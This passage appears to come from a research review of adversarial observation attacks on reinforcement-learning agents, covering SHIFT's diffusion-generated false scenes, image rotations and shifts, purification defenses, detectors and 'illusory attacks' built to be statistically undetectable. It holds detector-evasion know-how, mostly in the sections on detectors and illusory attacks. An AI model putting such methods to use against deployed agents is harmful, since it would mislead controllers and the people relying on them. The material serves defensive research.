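Purification relies on the attacker adding noise to the true scene, which produces a frame that the game never shows. An attacker can instead show a different valid frame, such as a Pong frame with the ball somewhere else. Even a perfect purifier would leave this false frame unchanged, because there is no noise to remove.

An attacker who changes what the scene shows has to exceed the pixel budgets of the earlier tests. Moving the ball in Pong, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than 15/255. A belief set then loses its guarantee, and SA-DQN and RADIAL were not trained for such changes. But a per-pixel budget only approximates what a person or a detector might notice, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

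### Rotating, shifting and blurring the image

Some attacks exceed the budget without changing what the scene shows. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested simple image changes that require no knowledge of the policy, including rotations of a few degrees, shifts of one or two pixels, blurring, and changes in brightness and contrast. In Pong, an ordinary agent scored −20.6 when the image was tilted by 3 degrees. In BankHeist, a tilt of 1.4 degrees lowered the score to 2, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimizes its perturbation against the policy, lowered it to 15.

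Smoothness training gave little protection. In BankHeist, SA-DQN and RADIAL lost at least 88% of their scores under the changes, except that SA-DQN lost almost nothing to blurring. Korkmaz concludes that smoothness training makes policies more fragile than ordinary ones. The BankHeist results can't show this, because the ordinary agent lost at least 97% of its score under the same changes. Tests that varied the strength of each change give better evidence: over a wide range of brightness settings, the smoothness-trained policies collapsed while the ordinary policy lost almost nothing.

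Diffusion defenses largely withstand these attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports the following returns for DMBP, which denoises each observation using past estimates and is applied here to images.

| Change to the image | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
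| Blurring | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

Rotating or shifting a frame keeps the ball and paddles in the same positions relative to each other, so the frame still contains the information the agent needs. A tilted frame is also invalid, which gives a diffusion model trained on upright frames something to correct. After the researchers fine-tuned the diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted frames, DMBP scored 20 in Pong under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of (2, 1) pixels. However, a defender would have to anticipate the type of change to prepare this way.

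### What SHIFT tests

Sun, Liu, Ding and Zheng, two of whom developed DP-DQN, argue that purification had succeeded because earlier attacks could barely change the meaning of an image. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to show the agent a realistic but false scene that leads it to choose a worse action. SHIFT has two versions, which differ in the history that the false scene must fit.

SHIFT-O alters part of the current scene but stays consistent with the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crosswalk and left the rest of the view mostly unchanged. In Freeway, it added a car, which made the agent wait.

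SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has seen. In the driving example, the agent saw a view from beyond the crosswalk although the car had not reached the crosswalk. Each false frame follows plausibly from the last, so the agent sees a consistent trajectory that differs from the real one.

The paper assumes an attacker who sees the true state in real time, can practice in a clean copy of the environment, and knows the policy and every deployed defense. It is unclear how fully SHIFT uses knowledge of the defenses. The published procedure steers each frame with the agent's policy and Q-values and has no separate term for a cleaner, though Sun, Liu and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for some defenses. An attacker who optimized through the cleaner might do more damage.

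SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on an RTX 3090, compared with 0.02 seconds for PGD. At that speed, a live attacker could keep up only with an agent that makes at most five decisions per second. An Atari agent has about 67 milliseconds per decision, so SHIFT is too slow to attack it live, although the paper calls the method feasible for real-time use.

### Returns when every step is under attack

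The table gives average returns over ten runs when SHIFT steers the agent at every step. "O" and "I" are the two versions of SHIFT. Doom is a first-person shooter and AirSim is the driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong, O | Pong, I | Freeway, O | Freeway, I | Doom, O | Doom, I | AirSim, O | AirSim, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
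| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | −354.0 | −318.0 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | −375.0 | −337.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | −299.6 | −310.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | −335.0 | −336.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | −116.4 | −303.0 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | −184.8 | −302.0 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

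In Freeway, DP-DQN scores 28.5 to 30.8 points under bounded pixel attacks, but only 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In Pong, it loses by almost the maximum margin under both SHIFT attacks. Its four cleaned images probably all show the same false scene, so taking the worst case over them gives no protection.

SHIFT-O can do more damage than earlier attacks while changing fewer actions. In Freeway, it changed DP-DQN's action on 22.8% of steps, compared with 26.9% for a one-degree rotation. DP-DQN still earned a return of 27.2 under the rotation, so the actions that SHIFT-O induced must have been more harmful on average.

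The comparison with bounded attacks supports the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bounded attacks on DP-DQN may not have accounted for the diffusion model that cleans the observations. Nobody has ruled out that a pixel attack optimized through that model could make it add or erase a car.

DMBP's use of history helps it against SHIFT-O in Pong, where it scores −14.0 and DP-DQN, which doesn't use history, scores −20.6. In Freeway, the two methods score the same. History is less useful against SHIFT-I because the agent's record of the past is also false.

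In Doom, the averages alone don't show how often the agents succeeded. DP-DQN's average of −116.4 has a standard deviation of 173, which is roughly what one would expect if half the episodes went well and half ended near −300. Under SHIFT-I, its average is −303.0 with a standard deviation of 2.7, so it failed in every episode.

The results extend to agents with continuous controls. In a highway-driving task, a PPO agent's return was 23.3 without an attack. DMBP raised the return from 2.7 to 16.8 under an earlier attack, but only from 2.0 to 4.4 under SHIFT-O.

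### The milder cases

Sun, Liu and colleagues also let SHIFT attack only a quarter of the steps, choosing those where the best and worst actions differ most in value. SHIFT-O shows the true frame at all other steps. The table gives the resulting returns.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −20.8 | 19.6 | 55.0 | 20.8 |
| SA-DQN | −20.8 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 6.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 26.8 | −38.4 | 20.7 |
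| DP-DQN | −9.2 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| DMBP | −9.8 | 31.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

DMBP scores 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom, only 9% and 13% below an undefended agent that isn't attacked. DMBP accounts for much of the Freeway result, since the undefended agent scores 19.6 under the same attack. In Doom, the undefended agent still scores 55.0 under attack, so the attack was weak. In AirSim, DMBP scores only 2 points more than the undefended agent, well within the variation between runs.

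The SHIFT paper claims that its attack breaks all known defenses and reduces returns by more than 50% in various environments. The reduction exceeds 50% for every agent in Pong and Doom when SHIFT attacks at every step. In Freeway, the returns of DP-DQN and DMBP under SHIFT-O are about 35% below the undefended agent's clean return. Some of that gap may not come from the attack, because DP-DQN scored only 28.8 to 31.2 in Freeway without an attack in its original tests. The SHIFT paper gives no clean returns for the defended DQN agents, so the attack's share of the gap can't be determined.

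SHIFT-I steers only some steps, but it keeps showing the agent the false trajectory in between, so the agent doesn't see the true state again. Attacking fewer steps doesn't make the test milder: against DMBP in Freeway, the return was 13.8 with steering at 15% of the steps and 19.2 with steering at every step. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from hiding the real scene from the agent. The paper doesn't test an agent that watches an unrelated recording, a comparison that would show how much the steering adds.

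### Trained policies that score above purification

SA-DQN and WocaR score 19.4 and 20.2 under SHIFT-I in Freeway, well above DP-DQN's 10.6. An agent that always moves forward scores about 21 in this game, so these two policies' actions might not depend on the screen. Each policy also scores the same under SHIFT-O as under SHIFT-I, as we would expect if the false frames didn't affect it.

SA-DQN and WocaR must react to the true frames at least some of the time, because they couldn't otherwise score 27.6 and 26.8 when SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the steps. They probably use the true frames but mostly move forward when the frames are false. Counting how often they choose each action under attack would test this.

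In either case, a score of 19 or 20 is no better than that of an agent that can't see, so their advantage over DP-DQN isn't evidence of a successful defense. DP-DQN scores lower than a blind agent because it reacts to traffic that isn't there.

### Which detectors the researchers tried

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested two detectors in Freeway that compare each observed frame with the previous one. Both use the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how far brightness must move to turn one frame into the next. One detector raises an alarm after three unusually large distances in a row, and the other accumulates the distances with CUSUM.

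Both detectors caught every pixel attack at 15/255, as well as MinBest at 1/255. Both missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255, the one-degree rotation, the one-pixel shift and both versions of SHIFT. These misses are weak evidence about better detectors, because a constant tilt barely affects the distance between consecutive frames and adding one small car moves little brightness. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates.

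A third detector, DIRE, recognizes images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, denoises it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The difference is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones. DIRE flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames in Pong but only 3.2% of SHIFT-O's and 3.6% of SHIFT-I's. The researchers suspect that steering the frames toward harmful actions makes the difference larger, as it typically is for real images. They trained the detector on ordinary generated frames and don't report retraining it on SHIFT frames.

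The paper's other evidence of realism is partly circular. An autoencoder trained on clean frames reconstructs SHIFT's images with an error of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for PGD at 1/255 and 6.4 for the rotation. But SHIFT adjusts each frame to reduce this same autoencoder's error, so a low score is expected. An independent detector would be a better test.

The most relevant detectors have not been tested against SHIFT. The method of Lin, Liu and colleagues compares the policy's action on the observed frame with its action on a predicted frame. The two actions should differ when a car appears from nowhere. SHIFT-O should be easiest to catch when it attacks only some steps, because the false car then appears and disappears as false frames alternate with true ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues accept that a good enough detector might notice such inconsistencies, but think this is difficult in complex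 environments.

### The trilemma and the value of a second sensor

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a trilemma for attackers. An ideal attack would change the meaning of the scene, be consistent with what the agent has already observed, and stay close to the true scene, but existing attacks achieve at most two of these.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Agrees with the observed history | Stays close to the true scene |
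|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise with a small budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

This suggests a different defense against each attack. Purification handles pixel noise, and a check against history might expose SHIFT-O. Any trusted information about the true state could expose SHIFT-I. According to the paper, a single true state can reveal the attack if the agent receives it before the harm occurs.

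A second sensor could provide such information if the attacker doesn't control it. Suppose the camera shows that a car has passed the crosswalk, while a sensor on the wheels shows that it is still ten meters short. The disagreement exposes the false trajectory. The wheel sensor wouldn't reveal a pedestrian whom SHIFT-O had removed from the image, because the camera would still show the car in the right place. For that, the car would need radar or another sensor that can detect people. The second sensor therefore has to measure what the attacker would want to falsify.

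The trilemma describes current attacks but isn't a theorem. On the open number line from the belief-set example, adding 2 to every observation satisfies all three conditions. The false position is close to the true one and consistent with the history, and near a hazard it can change which action is best. Images often contain landmarks that make this harder. For example, if the ball in Pong always appeared two pixels too high, it would seem to bounce before it reached the lower wall. Sun, Liu and colleagues leave open whether an attack on images can do better on all three conditions.

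### When no test on the observations can succeed

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) identifies a limit that applies to every detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions. If the sequences an agent sees under attack have the same probabilities as those it sees normally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is zero, and no test can do better than guessing, however much data it has.

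Their simplest example has one decision and two possible states, A and B, which occur with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, and over many episodes this reveals the attack. An undetectable attacker always lies when the state is A and lies half the time when it is B. The agent sees B with probability

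1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

just as it would without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so the attacker gives up a little damage to avoid detection.

One "perfect" illusory attack for control tasks shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulates what would follow from it. Other attackers were trained to reduce the return while keeping the observed trajectories close to normal. The table gives the agent's return and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged by a detector. The detector uses a learned dynamics model and CUSUM, with a target false-alarm rate of 3%. The last two columns use the same perturbation budget.

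| Task | No attack | Perfect illusory attack | Learned illusory attack | Earlier learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 30 (3.1%) | 11 (3.7%) | 9 (100%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1205 (3.0%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1387 (100%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | 6 (2.9%) | −241 (0%) | −1644 (100%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | 679 (3.1%) | −261 (1.6%) | −762 (96%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as normal play. In a study, ten people watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an unattacked introductory video. They said the system was different in 34% of the unattacked videos, 32% of those with learned illusory attacks, and 81% of those with the earlier learned attack.

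The limit on detection depends on randomness in the environment. If the agent knows its starting state and every action has a fixed result, only one sequence of observations is normal for a given sequence of actions. An agent with an exact model could then detect any false observation. Random starting states and random events let the attacker show false observations that are still plausible. In these experiments, the attacker also had access to the environment's transition rule, which could help it keep the false observations consistent over time. According to the SHIFT paper, illusory attacks don't scale to images. SHIFT-I only approximates an illusory attack, so some detector might still catch it.

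The limit can also fail when the agent has information from outside the observed trajectory. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent can't see its true reward while under attack, but an agent that could see it might notice that the reward didn't match the scene. They recommend protecting the sensors and the channels that carry their readings, as well as developing better detectors.

### Defenses published since

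As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results for a new defense against SHIFT. The closest recent work is by Rathbun and colleagues, whose attack also makes a world model represent a different scene. But their attack uses small pixel changes within a fixed budget, so a defense against it wouldn't necessarily stop SHIFT.

Their results also show that the defense's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. In a navigation task, perturbations designed for the undefended model succeeded every time without the defense and at most 10% of the time with it. In a separate control task, where the attacker adapted to the defense and had a perturbation budget of 16/255, the defended agent's average return was 86 to 91, compared with 77 for an agent with no defense.
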